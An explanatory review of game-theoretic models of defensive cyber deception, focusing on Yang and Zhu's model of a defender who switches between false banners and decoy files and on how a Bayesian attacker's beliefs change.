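# Game-theoretic models of cyber deception with attacker beliefs and a limited number of switches

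## Defensive deception and games of hidden information

Defensive deception, in computer security, means giving an intruder false or incomplete information about the network he has broken into, so that he wastes time, heads for the wrong machine or reveals himself. It supplements ordinary defences such as access controls, which decide who may open what, and intrusion detection, which looks for signs of an attack. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) points out that those defences do poorly against attackers who subvert them or use a new kind of attack. Deception influences the attacker's decisions through his beliefs. This makes game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, a natural tool for studying it.

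Yang and Zhu (2025), in *When to Deceive*, use a software company's network as their example. The attacker starts at the web server, the only machine outsiders can reach, and moves through the IT department's machines, human resources and the developers' site, in that order, to the critical asset. The defender can activate a false banner, a line of text that misreports a server's software and version so that the attacker prepares for the wrong system. She can also activate decoy files, which Yang and Zhu treat as the more sophisticated technique. The attacker knows how far he has got but cannot see whether a deception is active, or which one. He has to judge from what happens to him, such as an exploit failing when it should have worked or a promising folder leading nowhere.

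Following these papers, the defender is "she" and the attacker "he".

### The forms of deception

Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, sorted 24 articles into six types of deception. They define deception as deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief or preventing them from holding a true one. Borrowing terms from biology, they use "mimesis" for creating a specific false belief, such as that a nonexistent database is real, and "crypsis" for hiding something real.

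The best-known mimetic device is the honeypot, a machine with nothing of value that the defender disguises as a target. Honeypots also help detect attacks. *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) notes that legitimate users have no reason to access a honeypot, so any activity there points to an attack.

Decoys resemble honeypots, but Pawlick et al. classify them as a type of crypsis called obfuscation. A decoy mostly serves to conceal the real thing beside it, whereas a honeypot is there to attract. In one model they survey, a network sends fake traffic alongside real traffic so that a jammer may attack the wrong route. Moving target defence is another type of crypsis, in which the defender keeps changing configurations or the placement of her defences so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. Two more cryptic types come mainly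 from work on privacy. Perturbation adds noise to sensitive data, and mixing passes many users' messages through a shared system so that an observer cannot link sender to recipient.

The sixth type, attacker engagement, is mimesis over many rounds, in which the defender reacts to what the attacker does. The contest at the software company fits this type best, though a defender who keeps changing her deception also uses an element of moving target defence. Only three of the 24 articles fell under attacker engagement. Most models of deception at that time covered a single encounter, in which the attacker has little chance to learn.

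### Intruders who stay

Learning matters most against an advanced persistent threat. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes this as an adversary with considerable expertise and resources who pursues his objectives repeatedly over an extended period and adapts to the defender's efforts to resist him. He may want to steal information continually, disrupt an organisation's work, or put himself in a position to do so later.

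Such intruders can stay for months. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The median dwell time, or how long an intruder was inside before being detected, was 14 days across all cases and 122 days in espionage cases. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that runs on network appliances, stayed for nearly 400 days in some cases. These figures include only intrusions that were eventually detected.

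A trick that fools people for three days is worth a good deal against an intruder who leaves within the week. It is worth much less against one who is still there in four months, because he has time to see through it and then time to act on what he has worked out. (The models count stages, roughly one move by each side, and nothing in them fixes how many days a stage lasts.)

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

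A game has players, actions for each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers saying how good each combination of actions is for each player. A strategy is a player's full rule for choosing actions. Huang and Zhu begin with a small security game in which an attacker either tries to escalate his access rights or does nothing, while the defender either permits or restricts escalation. In their version restricting costs her nothing, so she may as well always restrict. The choice becomes a real one if restricting also gets in the way of legitimate users. With invented numbers, her payoffs might be:

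| | Attacker does nothing | Attacker escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender permits | 0 | −4 |
| Defender restricts | −1 | 3 |

Suppose also that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, which makes the game zero-sum. Real attackers' preferences are rarely exactly opposite to their victims', but Huang and Zhu recommend the assumption as a worst case when the defender does not know what the attacker wants.

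No fixed pair of actions is stable here. If she permits, he escalates; if he escalates, she restricts; if she restricts, he does nothing; and if he does nothing, she would rather permit. The players can instead use mixed strategies, choosing actions at random with set probabilities. If she restricts half the time, her average payoff is −0.5 whether he does nothing or escalates (half of −4 plus half of 3), so he has no reason to prefer either. If he escalates one time in eight, she is also indifferent between her two actions. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided that the players may randomise.

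In the game above, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits first, and the follower responds to what he sees. To solve it, analysts work out the follower's best reply to each possible commitment, then pick the commitment that gives the leader the best outcome. Pawlick and colleagues found that security models often make the defender the leader, on the assumption that attackers study a system before they strike. The defender can gain by hiding her actual choice even when her strategy is public. If she commits to restricting, the attacker does nothing and she loses 1. If she commits to permitting, he escalates and she loses 4. If she commits to a coin toss, and he knows the odds but not the result, she loses only 0.5.

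### Private information

So far, both players have known the whole payoff table, but often one knows something the other does not. Game theorists call this private information the player's type. In Huang and Zhu's second example, a user who requests more access may be a legitimate employee or an attacker, and the request looks the same either way. Granting it helps the defender if the user is an employee and hurts her if the user is an attacker, so her decision depends on the probability p she assigns to the user being an attacker. If every gain and loss has size 1 and both types of user make the request, granting it is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p to her and refusing it is worth 2p − 1, so she should grant it when p is below one half.

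In defensive deception, the defender instead holds the private information, which is the deception, if any, that is active. This is called the mode, and the attacker has to assign a probability to each possible mode. Huang and Zhu compare an ordinary defender to a blind person competing with a sighted attacker in a lit room. Better detection would cure the blindness, while deception switches off the light. The comparison slightly understates the defender's advantage, because in the games considered here she knows which mode she has chosen and the attacker does not.

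An intrusion also unfolds over time, which a single payoff table cannot represent. The models therefore use a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953). In each state, both players choose actions. The state and the actions determine each player's payoff and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. Shapley required play to end eventually, a condition that an intrusion with a last stage satisfies. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped this requirement.

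At the software company, the state is the attacker's position on the path. Suppose an undisturbed attacker advances with probability 0.8 at each stage, good defence cuts this to 0.3, and an attacker who doesn't advance stays where he is. The four moves from the web server to the asset then take 5 stages on average without the defence and a little over 13 with it. If the attacker will be gone after ten stages, that difference may determine whether he reaches the asset.

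### Bayes' rule

An attacker who cannot see the mode can still infer it from what happens to him. The standard model of such inference is Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [sum over every hypothesis H′ of P(E given H′) × P(H′)].

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence, and the left-hand side is the posterior. The rule gives more weight to hypotheses that made the evidence likely.

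Say the attacker starts with a probability of 0.2 that a deception is active and 0.8 that there is none. An attempt to advance fails with probability 0.6 under the deception and 0.3 without it, independently each time. He tries twice and fails twice:

After the first failure: (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.36 = 1/3.

After the second failure: (0.6 × 1/3) / (0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 1/2.

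Each failure doubles the odds of deception, because failure is twice as likely under it. A success on the first attempt would have lowered the attacker's probability of deception to 1/8. An attacker who starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever happens, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the prior odds. Bayesian models of deception therefore need an attacker who initially gives deception some positive probability.

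### Why timing is a problem

The two failures in that calculation are what the defender wanted from her deception, but they also made the attacker suspicious. A stronger technique would raise his suspicion faster. If attempts failed with probability 0.9 under deception, a single failure would raise his belief that deception is in use from 0.2 to about 0.43. A technique that left his chances of failure unchanged would give him no evidence of deception, but it would not slow him down either. This trade-off arises when deception works by obstructing the attacker. It need not arise otherwise, because he can learn only from what he observes. An attacker who steals forged documents and never checks them, for example, is deceived without becoming more suspicious.

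The defender's behaviour can also reveal her mode if it differs between modes and the attacker can observe it. She can limit this leak by randomising. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) analyses a game in which the defender has one of two types and divides her resources along the attacker's route. She randomises at the start so that, after observing her, he assigns the two types probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47. She then acts the same way whichever type she is, so his belief does not change until he reaches a critical fork, where he has no reason to prefer one branch to another. The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so his beliefs must fit the strategy she actually uses, and he cannot do better by changing his own strategy.

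When a deception stops working, the defender needs another, and she has few. *When to Deceive* assumes that an attacker who has recognised a technique will not fall for it again, so each technique works only once. It also assumes that cost limits how many techniques she can activate during an intrusion. The survey by Pawlick and his colleagues reports an objection from Rass and colleagues that ordinary mixed strategies average the payoff over random configurations without including the cost of changing from one configuration to the next.

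A defender who switches deception techniques too early gives up one that the attacker still believes, but if she waits too long, he will have adjusted and may be one move from the asset. Even with only two unused techniques and ten possible moments for switching, there are 90 timetables that use both. A timetable is also a crude plan, because the right moment to switch depends on where the attacker is and what he believes. In both *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) and *When to Deceive*, Yang and Zhu handle this by placing a decision about when to switch on top of the stage-by-stage game. The defender cannot observe the attacker's belief, and can include it in her planning only because the model assumes that he reasons by Bayes' rule from a prior she knows.

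## A model of a defender who switches deception techniques

Yang and Zhu published their model of switching in *When to Deceive* in May 2025 and extended it that September in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning*. The model's lower layer is the stage-by-stage game, and its upper layer is the defender's decisions about switching.

### The game while one mode is active

Time runs in stages, k = 0, 1, …, K. The horizon K is the last stage the attacker spends in the system. At each stage the attacker is at some position s and one mode θ is active. The defender picks an action a_d and the attacker picks an action a_a, neither seeing the other's choice. Each player then receives a payoff that depends on the mode, the position and both actions, and the attacker moves to a new position s′ (or stays where he is) with probability

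T^θ(s′ | s, a_d, a_a).

Each player maximises the expected sum of their own payoffs, with a payoff k stages ahead multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; at 0.9, a payoff ten stages ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The defender calculates this sum for the active mode. The attacker doesn't know which mode is active, so he averages over all of them, weighting each by his belief b.

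The superscript on T means that a mode changes how the system behaves as well as how it looks. By contrast, in the Cyber Deception Game, which Vayanos and Vorobeychik (2018) introduced with several colleagues, the defender falsifies the answers that machines give to a network scan, which hurts the attacker by leading him to a bad choice. In the switching model, the attacker's odds of advancing can differ between modes even when the two actions and his position are the same. A deception can therefore slow him even when he has chosen well, though his slower progress may reveal the deception.

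This suits decoy files, since an intruder can't recover the hours he spends opening fakes. It fits a false banner less obviously, because the banner doesn't change the server. The best argument for applying it to banners is probably that an attacker who distrusts the banner still has to find out what the server is really running.

### The numbers in the example

The software company's attack path has five positions, from the web server (s₁) to the critical asset (s₅). The defender uses no deception in mode 0, the false banner in mode 1 and the decoy files in mode 2.

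Each player chooses among three levels of effort, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and each level suits the mode with the same number. A player "matches" by choosing the level that suits the active mode. Yang and Zhu's examples of effort include access controls and behavioural analytics for the defender, and standard exploitation and privilege escalation for the attacker. They don't explain why privilege escalation, for example, would be the right response to decoy files, so the levels are best read as labels.

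The table combines the published payoffs with the attacker's chances of moving one position forward. The attacker's payoff is always minus the defender's.

| Efforts | Defender's payoff | Advance, no deception | Advance, false banner | Advance, decoy files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the defender matches | 10 | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Both match | 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Only the attacker matches | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
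| Neither matches, hers is higher | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Neither matches, his is higher | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neither matches, equal efforts | 0 | not listed | not listed | not listed |

The attacker's ability is 0.8 and the defender's is 0.5. If the attacker matches and the defender doesn't, he advances with probability 0.8 − θ/10 − l/β, where l is the number of his position. If she matches too, subtracting her ability gives 0.3 − θ/10 − l/β. The parameter β controls how much harder the later steps are. Yang and Zhu set it to infinity, so position makes no difference. If neither player matches, he advances with probability 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 when her effort is higher and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 when his is.

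At the end the defender also receives a final payoff that depends on how far the attacker has got: 100 if he is still at the web server, 50 at IT, 10 at human resources, 0 at the developers' site and −100 at the critical asset. Yang and Zhu try horizons of 5, 10 and 20 stages and budgets of 0, 1 and 2 switches. They give no values for the discount factor, the attacker's initial belief or the upper layer's belief threshold. According to the September paper, the form of the probabilities comes from an experiment in which expert attackers outperformed less experienced ones, but the modellers chose the values themselves.

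Two cases appear to be missing from the published table of advance probabilities. One is the case of equal wrong efforts, which matters little. The other is the case in which the defender matches the mode and the attacker doesn't. This gap is serious because deception is meant to produce that case, and anyone who wants to reproduce the results has to fill it in. A fooled attacker should presumably do no better than one who has understood the situation, so the missing value should lie between 0 and the "both match" figure. With decoy files that range is narrow, from 0 to 0.1. With no deception it runs from 0 to 0.3, so an attacker who needs four advances in ten stages could have anywhere from no chance to a 35% chance of reaching the asset.

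### What the payoffs make the players do

If only one stage mattered, the defender would match the mode, which she knows. Matching earns her 5 or 10, and anything else earns her at most 1. Her only reason not to match would be to mislead the attacker for the sake of later stages, and doing so would lower her current payoff by at least 5.

The attacker must then guess the mode. He loses 5 if he is right and 10 if he is wrong, so his expected loss from preparing for mode a is 10 − 5b(a), where b(a) is the probability he gives to that mode. Suppose he gives 0.2 to no deception, 0.5 to the banner and 0.3 to the decoy files. His expected losses are 9, 7.5 and 8.5, so he prepares for the banner. If the decoy files are active instead, the defender gains 10.

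This calculation leaves out the critical asset, because the stage payoffs are the same at every position and the final payoffs enter only the upper layer. As modeled, the attacker in the lower layer gains nothing by advancing, except evidence about the mode. A real intruder wants the asset. He may well choose the same effort, since guessing the mode correctly should help him advance, but whether it does depends on the missing probability.

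In another odd case in the table, the attacker does better by preparing for the wrong technique. When decoy files are active and the defender has wrongly chosen effort 0, an attacker who correctly prepares for decoy files advances with probability 0.6, while one who wrongly prepares for a banner advances with probability 0.7. This probably does not harm the results, because a defender who knows her own mode has little reason to choose effort 0 there. But it suggests that Yang and Zhu chose the entries to illustrate the method and did not derive them from an account of how intrusions work.

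### What each player sees

The defender sees the attacker's position and knows the mode, which favors her. The intruders in Mandiant's figures stayed for weeks or months before anyone detected them, but this defender follows her intruder from the first stage. It is also unclear why she doesn't remove him. Defenders sometimes leave an intruder in place to study him, but Yang and Zhu don't offer that explanation. They recommend better intrusion detection to shorten the horizon, even though the defender in their model already knows where the attacker is. The horizon is also fixed, so the attacker plans as if he knew the stage at which his access will end.

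The attacker sees only his position. He can't also see his payoffs, because he could infer too much from them. Against a defender who matches, for example, he would know from a loss of 5 that he had just guessed the mode. Pan, Guan and colleagues state this restriction explicitly in *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games*, where neither player learns the payoffs during play. In the switching model, the restriction follows from the list of what the attacker observes.

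The attacker also holds a belief, which he updates by Bayes' rule as he advances or gets stuck. Yang and Zhu define his strategy as a rule that takes only the stage and his position and returns probabilities for his three efforts. The modeller uses the belief to calculate this rule, but the finished rule treats all attackers who reach the same position at the same stage alike, even if their histories differ.

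This simplification loses no information if the attacker's chance of advancing in each mode never changes. An attacker who is at human resources at stage 5 has advanced twice and failed three times, and the order of those successes and failures makes no difference to Bayes' rule. His position and the stage number therefore contain all his evidence about the mode. The simplification starts to matter when efforts vary from stage to stage, because a failure is then stronger evidence at some stages than at others. Two attackers at human resources at stage 5 could then reasonably disagree about the mode.

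The alternative is to let the strategy depend on everything the attacker has observed, as Pan and colleagues do. Their attacker's rule takes the full history of moves by both sides. The number of possible histories grows quickly. Even an attacker who remembers only his own efforts and whether each one worked has six possible experiences per stage and up to 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) histories after ten stages, while a rule based on position needs five entries per stage.

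### The layer that switches

Only the defender makes decisions in the upper layer. At each stage she considers the attacker's position, his belief, the current mode, the number m of switches she has left, and the set of techniques she has already used. She then stays with the current mode or switches to an unused one. If she switches, m falls by one and the new technique is added to the used set. Both players then act, the attacker's next position is drawn from the chosen mode's probabilities, and he updates his belief. A switch therefore takes effect within the same stage, with no setup delay. The full set of these decisions is her switching plan, which the September paper calls a playbook.

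The upper layer sets the mode in which the lower-layer game takes place. The lower layer supplies both players' strategies and the beliefs that go with them, which the upper layer uses to estimate the value of staying in that mode or switching. This estimate includes stage payoffs only while the attacker's belief in the true mode is at or below a threshold η, and it also includes the final payoff.

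The two kinds of payoff are similar in size. Over 20 stages, successful deception can earn the defender up to 200, twice what she loses if the attacker reaches the asset. A defender who maximises the total might therefore accept some extra risk to the asset in exchange for deceiving the attacker for more stages. The upper layer adds up payoffs without discounting them, so the layers weight later payoffs differently unless γ equals 1.

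*When to Deceive* describes its two layers as a Stackelberg game, with the upper layer as leader and the lower layer as follower. This stretches the usual meaning of the term, because the follower is an entire game that includes the defender as a player, and the attacker does not see the upper layer's choice. Yang and Zhu (2025) present another two-layer model from the same year in *A Multi-Resolution Dynamic Game Framework for Cross-Echelon Decision-Making in Cyber Warfare*. Its upper layer is itself a Markov game, played over a coarser set of states, so the attacker can be strategic at both levels.

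In the switching model, the attacker is strategic only at the lower layer. Yang and Zhu calculate the lower-layer strategies as though the active mode will last until the end of the intrusion, and only then let the defender decide when to change it. So the attacker is unsure which mode is active but never considers that it might change, and he gets no signal when it does. Suppose he is 95% sure that the banner is active when the defender switches to decoy files. He keeps preparing for the banner, and gives decoy files at most a 5% chance, until he sees enough from his own progress to change his mind. An attacker who knew that the defender could still switch would be less confident from the start, and would treat a sudden change in his progress as a sign that she had done so. The model probably overstates the value of a switch against such an attacker.

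The September version partly makes up for the fixed plan. During an intrusion, the defender recalculates the lower-layer strategies a few stages ahead from the attacker's current position and belief, then consults the switching plan. This lets her respond to surprises, but the attacker still doesn't expect a switch.

### Why each technique works only once

The rule that each technique works only once assumes that an attacker won't fall again for a deception he has recognised. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) offers some support for this, holding that experience with deceptive devices helps attackers recognise techniques they have met before. It also says that less experienced attackers recognise mainly default configurations and odd network layouts. If so, a defender who reconfigures a decoy might fool at least some attackers twice. Yang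 and Zhu allow for improved deceptions in their September paper, and the natural way to represent one is as a new mode.

The rule is stricter than its stated reason requires, because it retires a technique as soon as the defender switches away from it, whether or not the attacker detected it. For example, the defender cannot reuse a banner that was active for only one stage and that the attacker never suspected. A rule closer to the stated reason would retire a technique only if the attacker's belief in it had passed the threshold while it was active. The model already tracks this belief, so the change would require one yes-or-no entry per technique, which is no more than the used set requires now.

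A recognised technique probably also retains some value. An intruder may know that a folder contains decoys and still not know which files they are. In the example, deception still slows an attacker who has identified the mode. He will match it, and if the defender matches it too, the attacker advances with probability 0.3 without deception, 0.2 with the banner and 0.1 with the decoy files. The four moves to the asset then take him about 13, 20 and 40 stages on average. His chance of completing them within ten stages falls from 35% without deception to 12% with the banner and about 1% with the decoy files.

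The defender can keep this protection by leaving the decoy files running, but she can't return to them after switching to the banner. If the attacker then sees through the banner, she has to stay with it, even though it is the weaker of the two techniques the attacker has recognised. She also can't go back to using no deception, even though this might help her, since an intruder who has come to expect tricks might waste time on genuine machines.

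### Counting switches or pricing them

The other limit is the switching budget M, the largest number of switches the defender may make, which can't exceed K. In the example, a defender who starts without deception has two techniques to switch to and can use each only once, so M restricts her only when it is 0 or 1.

Yang and Zhu justify the budget M by cost, giving honeypots as an example of a technique too expensive to use without limit. But most of the expense of a honeypot comes from building it and keeping it convincing, and M counts how often the defender activates techniques she has already deployed. A defender who runs six honeypots all year and switches once would therefore have a low cost by this measure, despite the expense of the honeypots.

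Other models constrain the defender differently. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) limits how many honeypots she can deploy and maintain, and *Beyond Best Response* (2026) gives each network node its own deception cost. The model closest to Yang and Zhu's is in Zheng's *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense* (2019), where the defender also decides when to change her system and incurs a migration cost that depends on the configuration. Yang and Zhu count every change as one switch, even though filling a file store with plausible forgeries would take more work than changing a line of text on a server.

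Limiting the number of switches also leads to different behaviour than penalizing each one. Under a limit of two, the first two switches carry no penalty and a third is impossible. A defender with one switch left near the end of the game should use it for any gain, even a hundredth of a point. If each switch lost her 3 points, she would switch only if she expected to gain more than that. Adding a penalty would be a small change to the model. The model would subtract it from the value of switching, and its size would depend on the old and new modes.

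A limit on the number of switches makes more sense when the scarce resource is something other than money. A security team may get only two maintenance windows during an intrusion, or may worry that every change to a live network risks breaking it for its users. In those cases M describes the constraint reasonably well. It is also easier to estimate, because a defender can usually say how many changes she could make, but few could measure the burden of each change in the same units as the loss of the critical asset.

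## How the attacker's belief changes

A defender who can switch only a few times needs to know how long each deception will fool the attacker. In the switching model, that depends on how the attacker revises his belief b each time he advances or gets stuck.

### Learning from a move

Suppose the attacker was at position s and is now at s′, which may be the same place. To apply Bayes' rule, he needs the probability of that move under each mode. One way to get it is to average over everything the two players might have done:

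L(θ) = Σ T^θ(s′ | s, a_d, a_a) × π_d(a_d | s, θ) × π_a(a_a | s).

The sum runs over all pairs of efforts. The strategies π_d and π_a give the probability that each player chooses each effort, and the defender's depends on θ because she knows the mode. His new belief is

b′(θ) = L(θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ L(θ′) b(θ′).

Yang and Zhu use this version for planning, before anyone has acted. During the intrusion itself they put in the efforts that the players actually chose, so the averaging disappears:

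b′(θ) = T^θ(s′ | s, a_d, a_a) π_d(a_d | s, θ) π_a(a_a | s) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ T^θ′(s′ | s, a_d, a_a) π_d(a_d | s, θ′) π_a(a_a | s) b(θ′).

The attacker's own strategy π_a doesn't depend on the mode, so it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same number and cancels. His updated belief therefore depends on the effort he chose, through T^θ, but not on how likely he was to choose it.

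The planning version keeps π_a, because it sets the weights inside each sum. This averaging loses the information about which kind of attempt the attacker made. Suppose one kind fails with probability 0.2 without deception and 0.7 with it, while another fails half the time either way. A failure of the first kind multiplies the odds of deception by 3.5, and a failure of the second kind leaves them unchanged. An attacker who uses each kind half the time and averages over them would multiply the odds by about 1.7 after any failure.

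### What the attacker has to see and know

The execution version has the opposite problem, since it includes the defender's effort a_d. The attacker can use it only if he sees what she did, but Yang and Zhu list his position as the only thing he observes. The formula probably comes from *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019), where the hidden fact is whether the defender is sophisticated or primitive. That paper explicitly assumes that each player sees the other's action one stage late. It also describes the version based on position alone as an approximation, which groups together all the pairs of actions that lead to the same place and uses much less memory.

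At the software company, the stage payoffs give the defender an incentive to match her effort to the mode. If she always does so and the attacker sees her effort, he knows the mode for certain after one stage, however subtle the deception is.

An intruder is more likely to see consequences than efforts. In *A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (2020), for example, neither player can accurately observe what the other does, but an attacker who hits a disguised system receives the payoff of the real one and can learn from that. For the switching model, the natural compromise is to fix the attacker's own effort, which he remembers, and average only over hers:

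b′(θ) is proportional to b(θ) × Σ_{a_d} T^θ(s′ | s, a_d, a_a) π_d(a_d | s, θ).

*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) uses an update of this kind, although the uninformed player is a defender looking for an intruder. The defender conditions on her own action and on what she observed, and averages over what the intruder may have done.

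All these versions also require the attacker to know π_d, the defender's strategy in every mode, including modes she isn't using. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium assumes he knows it, but it is hard to see how he would find it out. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025) encounters this problem in a game where the attacker receives a signal from a machine that may be a honeypot. Suppose a fifth of the machines are honeypots and half of all machines send a certain signal. Perhaps both kinds send it half the time, or 40% of normal machines and 90% of honeypots do. The overall frequency is the same in both cases, so the model gives the attacker the normal machines' rate and lets him work out the honeypots' rate. Even then he needs many rounds to estimate the overall frequency, and an intruder at the software company may have only ten stages.

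### How fast he learns

An attacker who observes only his own progress might initially believe there is a 0.1 probability that he is being deceived. Each attempt to advance succeeds with probability 0.8 without deception and 0.3 with it. A failure is therefore 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely under deception, so each one multiplies his odds of deception by 3.5. His belief rises to 0.28 after one failure, 0.58 after two in a row and 0.83 after three.

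He won't always fail, though. With deception active he still advances 30% of the time, and each advance multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. It is easier to follow the logarithm of the odds, because there the evidence adds up. A failure adds ln 3.5 = 1.25 and an advance subtracts 0.98, so on average each stage adds

0.7 × 1.25 − 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.58.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)], where P is the true distribution of outcomes and Q is the rival one. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The divergence isn't symmetric, so the direction of the comparison matters. As *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains, the log-likelihood ratio rises on average by D(P‖Q) per observation when P is true and falls by D(Q‖P) when Q is true. If there were no deception here, the attacker's log-odds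 of deception would fall by an average of 0.53 per stage.

A milder technique that only cuts his chance of advancing from 0.8 to 0.6 teaches him about 0.10 nats a stage. To go from a belief of 0.1 to one of 0.5, his log-odds have to rise by ln 9, or 2.2. Dividing by the learning speed gives a rough average time, ignoring the amount by which the last observation overshoots:

| | Strong technique | Mild technique |
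|---|---|---|
| Chance of advancing | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Advances prevented per stage | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Learning speed, nats per stage | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Stages until belief reaches 0.5 | about 4 | about 21 |
| Advances prevented by then | about 1.9 | about 4.2 |

A technique that slows the attacker more is also found out sooner, and the penalty grows faster than the benefit. For small effects the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the change in his chances, so halving the slowdown cuts the learning speed to about a quarter. Against an intruder who stays for 20 stages, the mild technique prevents more advances before he catches on. Against one who will be gone after five, the strong technique is better, because the mild one prevents only a single advance in that time. (This counts a deception as finished once he believes in it, which is harsher than the published transition probabilities,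 where a recognised deception goes on slowing him.)

The learning speed is useful even if attackers don't follow Bayes' rule. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews methods for detecting a change in a stream of data and gives a lower bound on the delay of any such method. If a method's false alarms are on average γ observations apart, and γ is large, it needs at least about ln γ divided by the divergence observations to detect a change. An attacker who accepts an average of one false alarm per hundred stages would therefore need at least about 8 stages to notice the strong technique and about 44 to notice the mild one. People with biased judgement may take longer.

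The attacker has some control over how quickly his belief changes, because the divergence depends on his actions. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) makes this point for a decision-maker whose environment may change, since some policies reveal the change sooner than others. The attacker could use a stage to try something that he expects to gain him little, but that would have a very different result if a deception were active.

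The attacker learns more slowly with the software company's numbers than in the illustration. Suppose decoy files are active, the defender matches, and the attacker prepares for no deception. If he were right about the mode, he would advance with probability 0.3. His actual probability is missing from the published table but lies between 0 and 0.1, so his learning speed is between 0.36 nats per stage (at 0) and 0.12 (at 0.1). Starting from a belief of 0.1, he would need seven stages to pass one half at the faster speed and about 19 at the slower. The horizon is ten stages, so the missing value determines whether he recognises the decoys before the game ends. If he saw the defender's efforts, as the execution formula supposes, he would need only one stage. How long a deception lasts in this model therefore depends more on two modelling choices, the missing probability and whether the attacker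 sees the defender's efforts, than on the deception itself.

### The belief window

Yang and Zhu measure how long a deception works by the stretch of stages during which the attacker gives the true mode a low probability. Formally, a belief window with threshold η is an interval from k₁ to k₂ such that

b^k(θ) ≤ η for every stage k in the interval,

where θ is the true mode and b^k is his belief at stage k. In the case of the three failures, a threshold of 0.5 gives a window of two stages, since his beliefs at the start of the first two are 0.1 and 0.28. A threshold of 0.8 gives three. A window can also reopen. If he advances when his belief is 0.58, it drops to 0.34.

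They also define a version based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) ln b(θ).

The entropy of the attacker's belief, H(b), is zero when he is certain of the mode and highest when he finds all modes equally likely. With three modes, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10. The entropy window lasts while H(b) stays at or above a threshold ζ.

One window can be open while the other is closed. Suppose decoy files are active and the attacker is 98% sure that there is no deception, with 1% each for the banner and the decoy files. The belief window is open because he gives the truth only 1%, but his entropy is 0.11, so the entropy window is closed for most thresholds. If he instead gives 60% to the decoy files, 30% to no deception and 10% to the banner, the belief window is closed at a threshold of 50%, but his entropy is 0.90 and the entropy window may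 well be open. Entropy measures how unsure he is, not whether he is wrong. It therefore suits crypsis, which hides the truth, but is a poor measure of mimesis, which works best when the attacker is confident of something false. Both terms come from Pawlick and colleagues' survey.

### Counting payoffs only while he is fooled

The upper layer uses the window to decide which stage payoffs count. At each stage the defender receives

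U = r_D if b(θ) ≤ η, and U = 0 otherwise,

where r_D is her ordinary payoff for that stage. Yang and Zhu adopt this because, in their view, she has an advantage only while the attacker is uncertain or wrong about the mode.

The ordinary payoffs already reward the defender for fooling the attacker, since a defender who matches earns 10 against a fooled attacker and only 5 against one who has guessed the mode. The threshold turns that 5 into 0, which doubles the benefit of fooling him from 5 points a stage to 10. It also makes her payoff drop suddenly in the middle of the belief scale, so a stage can be worth 10 points at a belief of 0.49 and nothing at 0.51, even if he chooses the same wrong effort in both.

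This matters for the model's main conclusion, that switching helps the defender. Once a technique's window has closed, its stage payoffs are zero by definition, and switching to a technique the attacker doesn't yet suspect makes them count again. Some of the measured gain from a switch would therefore appear even if the switch didn't change what the attacker did. This effect may be largest when the defender starts without deception. If the attacker correctly believes at the start that there is probably no deception, the window is closed from the first stage, and the defender's stage payoffs are zero however well she defends. Over ten stages of matched effort she would forgo 50 points, as much as the final payoff for holding him at the second position.

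The assumption doesn't fully determine the result, because the final payoff still depends on where the attacker ends up and the threshold doesn't change his probabilities of advancing. Its effect could be checked simply by setting η to 1, so that every stage counts, and recomputing the switching plan. Any remaining advantage would come from the attacker's mistakes and slower progress. The check would matter even more if a deception sometimes gave the defender negative stage payoffs, because the threshold would remove those losses from the total as soon as the attacker recognised the deception. In the published example, her stage payoffs are never negative.

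### When the mode can change

Both published updates use the old belief, b(θ), as the prior for the next stage. This is correct if the mode is fixed, as in Huang and Zhu's game, where the defender stays primitive or sophisticated throughout. It is a mistake in the switching model. When the defender switches, Yang and Zhu draw the attacker's next position from the new mode's probabilities but update his belief as though the defender had been in that mode all along.

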